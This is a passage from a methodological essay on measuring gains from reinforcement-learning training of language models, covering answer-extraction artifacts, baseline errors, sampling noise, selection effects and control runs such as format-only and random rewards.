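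Four of the seven pairs showed a clear gain that Lyu's extractor could read. They gave 46 comparisons, each combining a pair, a benchmark, a prompt and a public extractor. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with Lyu's, so the format share was 82%. The 95% confidence interval is 77% to 87%, but it accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Three pairs built on Qwen models supplied 98.5% of the total gain, so the 82% is weak evidence about other model families.

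The gain arose largely because the RL models boxed their answers more often. Among responses with an answer that Lyu's extractor could read, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the RL models'. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both groups used the box in 96% to 97% of such responses, and the extractors that read only the box showed almost no format gain. The format share was still 79% with the prompt that asked for a boxed letter, compared with 86% with the other prompt.

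To check whether this result was a product of the extractor, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the correct answers or which model had written each response. A third model settled disagreements. Their readings put the format share at 77%, compared with 82% using the extractor. The difference came mainly from responses in which the extractor had found no answer. The readings gave a correct answer in 52% of these for the RL models and 39% for the base models, so the extractor had slightly understated the real improvement. The check was inconclusive by the agreement criterion Lyu had set beforehand. It is unclear whether 77% and 82% really differ, but format accounted for most of the gain by either estimate.

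The share depends heavily on which extractor produced the original gain. It was 85% and 83% for the two extractors that rely mostly on the box, and 56% for one from the Qwen developers that also accepts letters in the text. Lyu's extractor had cut the gain on 500 science questions from 30.6 points to 9.8. On the same questions, the Qwen extractor gave a gain of 1.0 point, and a fourth extractor, which looks for a line such as "Answer: B", gave a loss of 1.8 points. Even the 9.8-point gain was probably too large, because the readers found the two models equally accurate, at 90%, on a sample of 80 of these questions.

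The larger pair, with 32 billion parameters, had a format share of only 2.1%. Its base model already boxed 99.2% of its answers when asked to, so RL had few formatting errors to fix. One pair isn't enough to tell whether the low share is due to the model's size, the base model or the RL recipe.

Answer format can also hide a gain. In a pilot with a Llama model, RL moved answers away from where Lyu's extractor reads them, and the score on 100 questions fell by 19 points. But among the responses the extractor could read, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.5%.

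Lyu did not split any published gain, since the prompts and some of the pairings of extractors with benchmarks were new. But in a survey of recent releases, at least 13 of 17 sets of multiple-choice results came from extracting answers from generated text, so the same error could have affected them. This error doesn't affect every gain. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train three models to write step-by-step instructions, and a judge model checked for mistakes serious enough to make the instructions fail. All three models gained more than 10 points, and they found that better compliance with the format did not explain this. The test came from the same collection of web procedures as the training tasks, so the result shows a real improvement on a held-out split, but it does not show transfer.

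### Published gains and better starting scores

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (May 2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven popular RL papers reported for their models before training. They compared these with scores from the models' developers or from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which measured many models under one standard set-up. Most of the seven papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that the right answer format, the recommended settings and a few worked examples in the prompt could produce the same improvement without any training.

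Two of the papers tested Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared random and other uninformative rewards with rewards for correct answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained on a single problem, and also tested putting that problem and a solution written by the model in the prompt instead of training on it. The table compares the reported gains with the better starting scores, which come from *A Sober Look* for the *Spurious Rewards* experiments and from the prompt test for the single training problem.

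| Model and training | Reported start | Better start | After training | Reported gain | Gain over better start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random reward | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 7B, reward for correct answers | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| 7B, one training problem | 51.0% | 75.4% | 79.2% | 28.2 | 3.8 |
| 1.5B, one training problem | 36.0% | 59.0% | 72.8% | 36.8 | 13.8 |

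A reader of the essay on LessWrong raised the good objection that the 64.3% came from a different harness than the scores after training. If that harness adds 15 points to every model, the gains are as large as Shao and colleagues reported. Chandak and colleagues agreed that both models should ideally be measured in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models. They added that two other papers had also measured the starting model at about 64%. The reader then settled on a weaker conclusion, that the criticised papers provide too little evidence to be confident in their claims. This is about as much as the essay can show, especially as its seven papers were chosen for their popularity and may not be typical.

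One of Lyu's pairs directly tests the objection. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reported that RL training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU. Lyu tested the model before and after training with the same harness. The scores were 24.0% and 55.8% with an extractor that reads only the box, and 53.6% and 57.4% with one that accepts answers in several places. For this pair, better marking did not add the same amount to both models, since it raised the starting score by almost 30 points and the trained score by less than 2.

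Shao and colleagues used the Qwen developers' official prompt, the default in a common RL program, and warned that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts. The exact wording is in some doubt, because *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which matched their other settings, describes their prompt as lacking the usual instruction to box the answer. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they reported that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default, nearly as much as training with random rewards had. They maintain that their main results hold across different prompts. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, also lowered the scores of the untrained Qwen models. After RL, the 7B mathematics model largely returned to the score it already had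 without the template.

Wang, Yang and colleagues published the prompt test themselves. On three of their six benchmarks, the 7B model did better with the training problem in its prompt than after RL. But they had found that problem by training a model on 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much its success on each varied, so the prompt still depended on training. With four standard worked examples instead, the 7B model scored 59.2% on MATH-500, and its average over the six benchmarks fell from 22.4% to 21.7%. For the smaller model, RL did much better than every prompt they tried. In the abstract of their final version, they now report that 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained with their best training problem went beyond format correction, based on a comparison with a format-only reward.

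A base model's low score is hard to interpret even when the harness reads every response correctly. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that these models learn to continue text plausibly, not to answer questions. Textbooks contain wrong answers followed by explanations of the mistake, so a base model may continue a question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. Training it to attempt an answer makes it more useful, since users no longer need a special prompt, but the benchmark gain does not show that it learned to reason better.

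### A fair comparison before and after training

Small changes to a prompt's punctuation can shift a benchmark score by many points, though developers often treat wording and punctuation as too minor to report. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in the prompt, such as a comma or a hash sign. Across 30 such characters, the difference between the best and worst MMLU scores was 18.3 points for a Llama model, 23.5 for a Qwen model and 29.4 for a Gemma model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, ranged from 33.0% to 78.6%. These extremes exaggerate the effect of an ordinary choice, but the standard deviation for GPT-4o was 8.8 points, which is still larger than many published gains.

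A developer can keep most of these effects out of a comparison with the following procedure.

1. Look for the starting model's best reasonable prompt, using problems that are not in the benchmark. Try it with and without the chat template, with an explicit instruction about the answer format, and with a few worked examples. Search for the trained model's prompt in the same way, and also test both models with the same prompt.
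2. Use the same harness, the same settings for randomness, the same number of attempts and the same token limit (the maximum length of a response) for both models. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists unequal budgets before and after RL among the main reasons to doubt published gains. Count the responses that hit the limit, because one of Lyu's base models hit it on 98.7% of questions.
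3. Store the responses and mark them twice, once with the benchmark's usual extractor and once by meaning. A person or a language model can do the second marking, without seeing the correct answer or knowing which model wrote the response.
4. Report both gains, name the extractor, and say in what share of each model's responses it found an answer. A low share for the starting model is a warning that developers can see before they train anything.
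5. Publish the individual responses, so that others can mark them again.

Grading answers by their meaning will not detect a habit such as guessing. If the starting model often leaves questions blank, the developer should also report its accuracy on the questions the model answered.

### How far chance moves a score

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, has 30 problems a year. A model that solves 20% of them before training and 25% afterwards has gone from 6 problems to 7.5, averaged over several attempts.

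The standard error of a score measures how far it typically falls from the model's accuracy on the larger pool of problems that the test stands for. If the model has accuracy p and makes one attempt at each of n problems, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.2 and n = 30, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores of 20% and 25%, it is 10.8 points, so the observed rise of 5 points is less than half a standard error. A developer would need about 1,090 problems for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

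Developers often let the model attempt each problem several times and average the results, as Wang, Yang and colleagues did with eight attempts on the smallest benchmarks. This removes only part of the error. Let V be the variance of the model's chance of success from one problem to the next, W the average variance of a single attempt at a given problem, and k the number of attempts. The standard error is then

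√((V + W/k)/n).

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving each of 24 problems and a 60% chance of solving each of the other 6, which averages 20%. Then V = 0.04 and W = 0.12. The standard error is 7.3 points with one attempt per problem and 4.3 with eight. More attempts can't bring it below 3.7, because the test has only 30 problems. A developer who cares only about those 30 problems can ignore V, but a claim about mathematical skill also covers other problems.

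A paired comparison reduces the remaining error by looking at the same problems before and after training. Both models usually find the same problems hard, so much of V cancels. With one attempt per problem, the developer counts the problems that only the trained model solved, g, and those that only the starting model solved, l. The gain is (g − l)/n, and its standard error is

√(g + l − (g − l)²/n)/n.

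If a model's score on 500 problems rises from 60% to 64% after training, treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.1 points, so the gain is only 1.3 standard errors. If the trained model solved 45 problems it had failed before (g) and failed 25 it had solved before (l), the paired standard error is 1.7 points and the gain is 2.4 standard errors. If g is 110 and l is 90, pairing hardly helps, and the gain is 1.4 standard errors. A report should therefore include g and l, or at least the results for individual problems.

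Even with pairing, very small tests can detect only large gains. An exact paired test calculates how often fair coin flips would give a split at least as uneven as g to l. On 30 problems with one attempt each, reaching the 5% level takes a net gain of at least six problems, or 20 points, and six is enough only if the trained model lost none of the problems the starting model had solved. Su and colleagues also cite Bowyer and colleagues (2025), who warn that the ordinary formulas can be misleading even for benchmarks with a few hundred problems.

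Some variation remains even without random sampling. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the untrained 1.5B model as downloaded, and again after their training program had saved it with more digits per number, without training it. With random sampling off, its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 39.6%. On 40 competition problems with eight attempts each, its score rose from 28.1% to 34.7%. For the 7B version, the average over six benchmarks changed by only 0.5 points, so developers have to measure this effect for each model.

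All of these calculations describe one trained model. A claim that a set of synthetic tasks improves models is about what would happen if someone ran the training again. The training seed, a number that starts the program's random choices, affects which tasks the model meets in which order and which attempts it makes at them, so two runs with the same settings produce different models. If the gains from such runs have a standard deviation s, the developer trains m of them, and the test itself contributes an error e, then the standard error of the average gain is roughly

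√(s²/m + e²).

In the example with 500 problems, e was 1.7 points. If s is 2 points, a single run has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 4-point gain is 1.5 standard errors instead of 2.4. Four runs reduce the standard error to 1.9 points. More test problems would reduce e but not s, so they can't replace additional training runs.

### Gains that come from choosing

Developers usually test a model on several benchmarks and then decide which results to emphasise. Suppose a developer measures ten benchmarks before and after training that has no effect, and the differences have independent errors, each with a standard error of 3 points. On average, five scores will rise and five will fall, so the average gain the developer reports depends on which benchmarks the paper includes.

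| Benchmarks reported | Average gain with no true effect |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0 points |
| Those that rose | 2.4 points |
| The best three | 3.2 points |
| The best one | 4.6 points |

The chance that at least one of the ten passes a test for improvement at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After seeing the scores, a developer may sincerely decide that the three benchmarks that improved are the ones that need the trained skill. The same thing happens with subsets of a benchmark, as when someone reports only the hard problems because scores improved on those.

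Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, has a similar effect. If ten equally good checkpoints take the 30-problem test above with eight attempts per problem, random sampling moves each score by about 2.2 points, and the best score will be about 3.4 points above their true level. With one attempt per problem, it will be almost 10 points above. The starting model's score isn't inflated this way, because the developer usually measures it only once.

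Wang, Yang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and normally reported the one with the highest average on the six test benchmarks. They also published the best score on each benchmark separately, which shows how much more selection can raise the results. For the 1.5B model trained on 1,209 problems, the average was 35.9% at the best single checkpoint and 38.0% when the checkpoint was chosen separately for each benchmark. That difference is small compared with the gain from the starting average of 17.6%. But for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on one problem, choosing separate checkpoints nearly doubled the average gain, from 1.5 points to about 2.8.

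Their tests on science questions avoid this bias because they chose the checkpoints using mathematics results. On ARC-Easy, the 1.5B model rose from 48.0% to 52.0% or 55.8%, depending on which single problem it had trained on, but fell to 42.2% after training on the 1,209 problems. The rises may still include gains from better answer formatting.

Critics' figures can also depend on which comparisons they include. Lyu's 82% covers only comparisons in which the public extractor showed a clear gain. This rule is sensible because a share of a near-zero gain means nothing. When Lyu included every readable comparison with any gain or loss, the share fell to 75%.

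A developer can avoid most of these problems by choosing the checkpoint and the prompt on a held-out split or on a benchmark that will not appear in the results. The developer should also fix the list of external benchmarks before anyone sees a score, and report all of them. For claims about individual benchmarks, the simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten benchmarks each must pass at 0.5% instead of 5%. As a further precaution, before generating any responses from the 32-billion-parameter pair, Lyu wrote down that a format share below 40% would restrict the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and stored a digital fingerprint of that statement with the program. The share was 2.1%, and Lyu reported the restriction.

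## Control runs: the same training without the useful signal

Even a perfectly measured gain shows only that the trained model does better than the starting model. Training teaches the model an answer format, changes how much it writes, and shifts its parameters in many small steps. It may also teach the skill that the synthetic tasks exercise. A comparison with the starting model can't separate the effect of that skill from the effects of the other changes.

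A control run repeats the training with one ingredient removed. Let S be the starting model's score, T the trained model's and C the control run's. The gain that developers usually report then has two parts:

T − S = (T − C) + (C − S).

The corrected gain is T − C, the trained model's score minus the control run's. The rest of the gain over the starting score S is C − S, which the training would have produced without the useful signal. In Shao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards produced 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained, so the corrected gain is 7.7 points, regardless of why random rewards helped.

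A corrected gain has a larger random error than an ordinary one, because the control run's score also varies with its training seed. With m runs of each kind, the standard error is roughly √(2s²/m + e²) instead of √(s²/m + e²), where s is again the standard deviation between runs and e is the test's own error.

### What each control can exclude

With a format-only reward, the model works on the same tasks and writes the same number of attempts, but the reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are right. If the gain disappears, neither exposure to the tasks nor a better answer layout was enough to cause it. This control can stop training the model early, because the usual kind of RL scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same task, and once they all have the right layout, they all score the same.

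A random reward doesn't have this problem. It still gives some attempts a higher reward than others, so the parameters keep changing, but not toward any consistent goal. This control shows whether the changes alone can raise scores, for instance by making the model's most common way of answering even more common.

SFT on the same problems replaces the reward with correct worked solutions, so it tests whether the content of the problems is enough to produce the gain. But unlike RL, SFT trains the model to imitate text it did not write, which can damage its other abilities. If the gain disappears under SFT, that damage may be the reason.

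The last common control trains the model on an unrelated task. It still rewards correct answers, but the task does not need the claimed skill. An example is adding long columns of numbers. Both the training and the answers should be as long as in the original run. Of these four controls, this is the best test for general effects of successful RL, such as a habit of working longer on each problem.

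### The ScaleLogic puzzles and tests

Wang and colleagues ran three of these four controls on ScaleLogic, the generator of logic puzzles about furry vertebrates. The generator has two main difficulty settings. Depth is the number of inference steps between the given facts and the conclusion. Expressiveness is the range of logical rules that a puzzle can use, and it has five levels:

1. Simple implications, such as "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal".
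2. Rules with "and", which require the model to establish two facts before it can apply the rule.
3. Rules with "not".
4. Rules with "or". If a pet must be a cat or a dog, the model has to rule out one of them or show that both lead to the same conclusion.
5. Rules that apply to anyone, which the model may have to use for more than one person in the same puzzle.

Each level keeps the rules of the levels before it. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of level and maximum depth, usually until it solved 90% of held-out puzzles. Doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of training steps at the simplest level and multiplied it by six at the richest. A theorem prover confirmed the answers to all 1,000 puzzles they checked from each configuration.

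Six of the eight external benchmarks consist mainly of mathematics or quantitative problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva. The other two are GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and a science and engineering subset of MMLU-Pro. The model attempted every problem eight times, and the overall score is the average of the benchmark scores. The puzzles gave the model no direct practice in the benchmarks' answer format, because they required answers between special tags and the benchmarks required them in a box.

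### The corrected gains

Wang and colleagues ran the controls at the richest level with a depth of 8, where RL took 98 steps to reach 90%. The RL runs differed only in the reward. For SFT, the model imitated about 100,000 correct proofs twice each, roughly matching the 200,000 attempts in the RL run. The third column gives the score of the model trained with the correct reward minus each row's score.

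| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average on eight benchmarks | Correct reward minus this row | Held-out puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 49.39% | 6.33 | 34.35% |
| RL, format-only reward | 49.36% | 6.36 | 37.43% |
| RL, random reward | 48.06% | 7.66 | 32.17% |
| SFT on proofs | 24.08% | 31.64 | 97.30% |
| RL, correct reward | 55.72% | – | 90.30% |

The corrected gain is 6.36 points over the format-only run and 7.66 over the random-reward run. Both are close to the original gain of 6.33, because neither control changed the benchmark scores much. This is good evidence that the correct reward caused the gain. There was only one run of each kind, so the random error is uncertain, but the two runs with uninformative rewards scored only 1.3 points apart.

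The average gain depends heavily on two small tests. The model scored 13.7 points higher than the format-only run on each of AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, which have 40 and 30 problems. These two tests account for more than half of the average gain, which would be 3.9 points without them. But the model did better than the format-only run on all eight benchmarks, including by 4.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.0 on OlympiadBench, which are much larger.

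The difference of 31.64 points from SFT is weak evidence of the reward's value, because SFT badly damaged the model. Some of the damage may be to how the model formats its answers. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so guessing would give about 25%, but the SFT model scored 9.22%. It must often have failed to give an answer that the harness could read, perhaps because it had practised ending its answers with the puzzle tags. The SFT learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change, was also ten times that of the RL runs, so a lower rate might have done less harm.

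The SFT results show most clearly that a high score on held-out puzzles doesn't guarantee gains on outside benchmarks. The SFT model solved 97.3% of the held-out puzzles, more than the RL model did, but lost half of its score on the external benchmarks. Its benchmark average had already fallen to 25.04% after one pass through the proofs, so the second pass was not the main cause.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on other logic problems. The model trained with the correct reward scored 8.2 points higher than the format-only model on the harder logical deduction problems from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 12.6 points higher on ZebraLogic. A model that had improved at logic should gain on these tests, but they also resemble the training puzzles more than competition mathematics does.

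### Dose and response

If a synthetic task teaches a skill, including more of the content that teaches it should usually produce a larger gain. Testing for this helps distinguish a learned skill from a side effect common to all RL training, which would not vary with the content of the puzzles.

For puzzles of depth 12, the gain over the starting model was 2.04 points with "and", 2.31 after adding "not", 4.90 after adding "or" and 8.10 at the richest level. Simple implications gave a gain of 0.49 points, with puzzles of depth 16 because shallower ones were too easy. However, models at the richer levels also trained for longer, with 12 steps for simple implications and 102 for the level that added "or". Wang and colleagues so also compared models after about 100 steps each. The gain still increased with each level, from 2.32 points to 6.33, so the extra training explains only part of the pattern.

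Deeper puzzles increased the gain mainly when the logic was rich. At the simplest level, the benchmark average never rose above 52%, even with puzzles 96 steps deep. At the richest level, the gain grew from 1.77 points at a depth of 4 to 10.66 at a depth of 14, after 414 training steps. The 10.66-point gain was the best result among 30 trained models, but it came from the setting where the trend predicts the largest gain, so picking the best of 30 probably explains little of it. Training the larger Qwen3-8B in the same setting raised its average by 9.60 points.

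The 10.66 points can't be treated as a corrected gain, because the control runs stopped at 98 steps and a random reward might help or harm the model more over 414. The dose comparison also can't separate the effect of more logic from the effect of longer answers, because answers tended to grow longer during training, especially with deeper puzzles and richer logic.

### How the model solves the puzzles

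A model rewarded only for its final answer might learn to reach it by invalid reasoning. To check for this, Wang and colleagues had the RL model attempt 500 new puzzles four times each, which produced 1,768 responses with correct answers. A program extracted each statement in these responses that someone had or lacked a property, and a theorem prover checked whether it followed from the given facts. The average response contained 50.5 such statements, of which 94.6% followed. In 89.4% of the responses, the earlier statements were enough to support the final answer. The true figure may be higher, because the program could miss arguments that worked by elimination or skipped steps.

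So the RL model usually solves these puzzles by valid deduction, but this does not show that deduction improved its mathematics. The SFT model did even better in the audit, with 98.2% valid statements and support for 97.7% of its answers, yet it did far worse on every external benchmark. It made only 6.6 statements per response because it had learned to write just the finished proof, while the RL model also wrote out much of its search.

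Another comparison shows how much of the gain depended on these particular puzzles. Wang and colleagues trained the same model, with the same RL method, on 3-SAT problems from a generator called SATURN. In a 3-SAT problem, the model must find true or false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. After 105 steps on problems with 12 variables, the benchmark average was 54.10%, compared with 55.72% after 98 steps on ScaleLogic. If the 3-SAT run is the control, the corrected gain is 1.62 points, which is hardly larger than the difference between the two uninformative rewards.

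Training on a different puzzle, 3-SAT, therefore produced about three-quarters of the 6.33-point gain. This is consistent with the model learning either a general skill of systematic search, which both tasks need, or a general habit that both tasks reward. ScaleLogic's clearer advantage is that its gains kept growing with difficulty, whereas those from 3-SAT had stopped by 10 variables.

The skill also has limits within the puzzles. Wang and colleagues tested models on puzzles deeper than any in their training, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per response so that the length limit would not cut off their answers. The models trained to depths of 12 and 14 still did better than chance at twice their training depth, but fell to about chance at three times that depth. This is some evidence against the idea that they learned a procedure that works at any depth. But a sound procedure with a small chance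 of error at each step would also fail on long enough proofs, so the drop doesn't show that the models relied on shortcuts.

### Longer answers as a rival explanation

The model's responses averaged 1,700 tokens at first. They grew to 5,600 with the correct reward, but shrank to 1,200 with the random reward and 900 with the format-only reward. The corrected gain therefore comes from comparing a model that learned to write much more with controls that learned to write less. The controls rule out many explanations, but they can't distinguish better logic from a habit of reasoning for longer.

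This is a serious possibility because the starting model had already learned to reason at length but had that ability switched off. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before responding, and a non-thinking mode. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the smaller models acquired both modes by learning from larger ones. When the user turns thinking off, the software inserts an empty block where the reasoning would go, and the model answers directly. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) treats the two modes of the 32-billion-parameter model almost as separate models, comparing it with other reasoning models when thinking is on and with ordinary chat models when it is off. Wang and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-4B with thinking off. RL may have taught it to reason at length in its visible answer, as it already could in thinking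 mode.

One example fits either explanation. The problem asks how many whole numbers k from −500 to 500 give the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) exactly one real solution. Both models turned it into a quadratic equation and looked for values of k that gave the quadratic a single root. The starting model stopped there and answered 2. The trained model also checked quadratics with two roots, which count if only one root is valid in the original equation. It found that this happens for every negative k and reached the correct answer, 501, in seven of eight attempts, while the starting model never did. Checking for the missing case could reflect better logic, or just a learned habit of not stopping at the first answer.

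Longer reasoning can produce large gains without any training. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models play a cooperative game about a simulated bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of games with thinking off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking and 59.7% with no limit. Turning on thinking with the 4,096-token limit reduced timeouts from 75 to 41 but raised losses from wrong actions from 97 to 109, so the model acted more often but not more accurately. Similarly, in *The Coupling Tax* (2026), doubling Qwen3-8B's thinking limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens raised its score on MATH-500 from 67.2% to 74.0%.

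In an earlier case, most of a gain turned out to come from response length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues of chat models trained by RL on human preferences. A reward based only on response length reproduced most of the improvement over SFT. This result is weaker evidence about mathematics than about chat, because people and models that judge chat responses often prefer longer ones, while a program that checks a final number does not give longer responses a higher score.

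Longer answers alone are unlikely to explain all of the gains on outside benchmarks, because a model can't keep raising its average accuracy just by writing more. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports on three models trained to give answers of different lengths. Average accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. The models' most common answer kept becoming more accurate as length increased, but their individual answers varied more.

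Several missing controls could separate the explanations. The simplest is to test Qwen3-4B on the same benchmarks with thinking on. If it outscores the puzzle-trained model, a developer could have gained more by changing a setting, though that wouldn't show why the puzzles helped. Running the puzzle training with thinking on would be more informative. The model would already reason at length, so a gain would be harder to attribute to learning to do so.

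Both comparisons need a high token limit, because a model that is still thinking when it reaches the limit may get no credit. Wang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens on the benchmarks. In an extreme case from *The Coupling Tax*, Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5% on GSM8K with thinking off but only 18.4% with thinking on and a limit of 512 tokens.

Another missing control would give the starting and trained models equal token budgets. If response lengths on the benchmarks are similar to those in training, the starting model could make three attempts at a problem, and take its most common answer, using slightly fewer tokens than the trained model uses for one response. A developer should compare the models at several budgets, since cutting off the trained model's responses at 1,700 tokens would be an unfair test. Repeating the puzzle training with a penalty for long answers would also help. If the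 model kept most of its gain while writing no more than before, longer reasoning could not be the main cause.

The reverse test is to train a model to write longer answers without teaching it logic, either by rewarding length alone or by using an unrelated task that needs long answers. If this raised the benchmark average by six points, the case that the model learned a transferable logic skill would be much weaker.

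### A format-only control for agents

The same method works for agents, models that act in an environment over many steps. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the model learns to predict what its environment will show after a given action. For example, after "go to sidetable 1", it might predict a mug and a tomato. The model gets a reward of 1 if an embedding model rates the prediction as close enough to what appeared, and 0 otherwise. It gets no reward for completing tasks.

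The researchers tested whether this training made the model better at completing tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service. The control run used the same interactions and amount of training but rewarded any prediction in the required format.

| Test and starting model | Before training | Format-only reward | Prediction reward | Corrected gain |
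|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 13.0% | 15.1% | 32.6% | 17.5 |
| τ²-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | 32.2% | 38.8% | 6.6 |

The control accounts for 2.1 of the 19.6 points gained on ALFWorld and 0.3 of the 6.9 gained on τ²-Bench. The τ²-Bench result is less certain because the reported margins of error are about half the gain. As with ScaleLogic, SFT on the same interactions lowered the scores, to 2.8% on ALFWorld and 27.9% on τ²-Bench.

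This is good evidence that learning to predict the environment caused most of the improvement, but it does not show which part of that knowledge helped. On τ²-Bench, for example, the share of invalid tool calls, such as calls to tools that do not exist, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. The format-only reward checked the layout of the predictions and gave no practice in choosing valid actions. Some of the gain may come from learning the environment's commands and some from learning to plan, and knowledge of particular commands would not transfer to an environment with different tools. The test tasks also came from the training environments, so the experiment did not test whether the gain transfers to an outside benchmark.

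### How much of the benefit lies in parameter statistics?

Before RL on reasoning tasks became common, researchers asked a similar question about synthetic pretraining. A new model starts with random parameters, and some starting points make later learning easier than others. Synthetic pretraining might help by moving the parameters into a better range, even if the model learns no transferable skill.

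Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, tested this with a model of 60 million parameters. They pretrained it on synthetic tasks and then fine-tuned it on six ordinary ones, including summarisation, reading comprehension and translation between programming languages. They measured the benefit of each starting point as a share of the benefit of pretraining on natural text:

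(score with this starting point − score from a random start) / (score after natural pretraining − score from a random start).

The best existing synthetic task, a set of three symbol-manipulation exercises called LIME, gave 67% of the benefit. A much simpler task called Set, in which the model copies a sequence and leaves out repeated symbols, gave 65%, and plain copying gave 46%. The tasks' designers had tried to imitate forms of reasoning or properties of language, but most of the benefit did not depend on such features.

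Wu, Li and Liang took a model pretrained on a synthetic task and calculated the mean and standard deviation of each block of parameters. They filled a new model with random numbers that had the same means and standard deviations. This preserved the typical size of the numbers in each block but destroyed their arrangement, and with it anything the model had learned about particular symbols or operations. On average, the new model still got 39% of the benefit of natural pretraining, or about 60% of the benefit of pretraining on the Set task.

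In summarisation, the model scored 18.9 from an ordinary random start, 32.8 after pretraining on Set, and 29.8 from a start that used only Set's statistics. Set's detailed structure therefore accounted for 3.0 of the 13.9 points gained. An even simpler control changed only the starting value of one group of scaling parameters, from 1.0 to 0.2, which raised the score to 28.2 without any pretraining.

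Later work on procedural pretraining, which uses data from simple algorithms before ordinary text, found a much larger role for structure. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small models on such data and then on algorithmic tasks. On one task, finding an item in a long list, pretraining on balanced brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. Accuracy dropped sharply when they shuffled the parameters within each layer, which kept the parameters' values but not their arrangement. When they instead shuffled the symbols in the training sequences, performance fell to that of a model with no procedural pretraining.

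In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the model tracks a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed. They repeated the 2022 control on an artificial task that requires following a chain of up to four links. Models with only the right parameter statistics learned somewhat better than those with an ordinary random start, but much worse than those with the intact parameters, especially on longer chains. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because both of the later groups ran this control on artificial tasks. Parameter statistics may still account for a large share of the benefit on summarisation or translation.

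In tests on questions about Wikipedia articles, Shinnick and colleagues used a closely matched task as the control. They kept the same input sequences but replaced the stack with a queue, where the first item added is the first removed. After ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, the 135-million-parameter model that had first trained on the stack task scored up to 3.9 F1 points higher than one with no synthetic pretraining. The queue models scored lower than those with no synthetic pretraining, even though all of them predicted ordinary text about equally well. The gains from the stack task were concentrated in questions where each step depends on the one before, and there was no consistent gain on questions that compare or combine separate facts. This is the pattern to expect if the model learned something specific about following a chain of steps.

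The benefit also depended on when the model trained on the stack task. It was largest when the task came before ordinary pretraining and smaller when the task came partway through. When the task came after pretraining, average performance on the Wikipedia questions didn't improve, even with the best learning rate tested. Evidence that a synthetic task teaches something useful at the start of pretraining therefore doesn't show that it can teach the same thing to an already pretrained model.

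## New ability or an ability the model already had

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 points when they rewarded only certain wrong answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random or wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. If the gain was real, the ability must have come from elsewhere, most likely from pretraining. The same could be true of a gain after training on synthetic tasks. In the ScaleLogic control run, random rewards slightly lowered the score, so noise alone was not enough to produce the gain in ScaleLogic. But a correct reward can also bring out an ability the model already had.

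Part of the 21.4-point gain came from a starting score that was too low. The gain is 6.5 points with the higher starting score that Chandak and colleagues used. Researchers still disagree about what produced this remaining gain.

### How random rewards can change a score

Shao and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method for training models to reason. It works in three steps.

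1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, for example 16.
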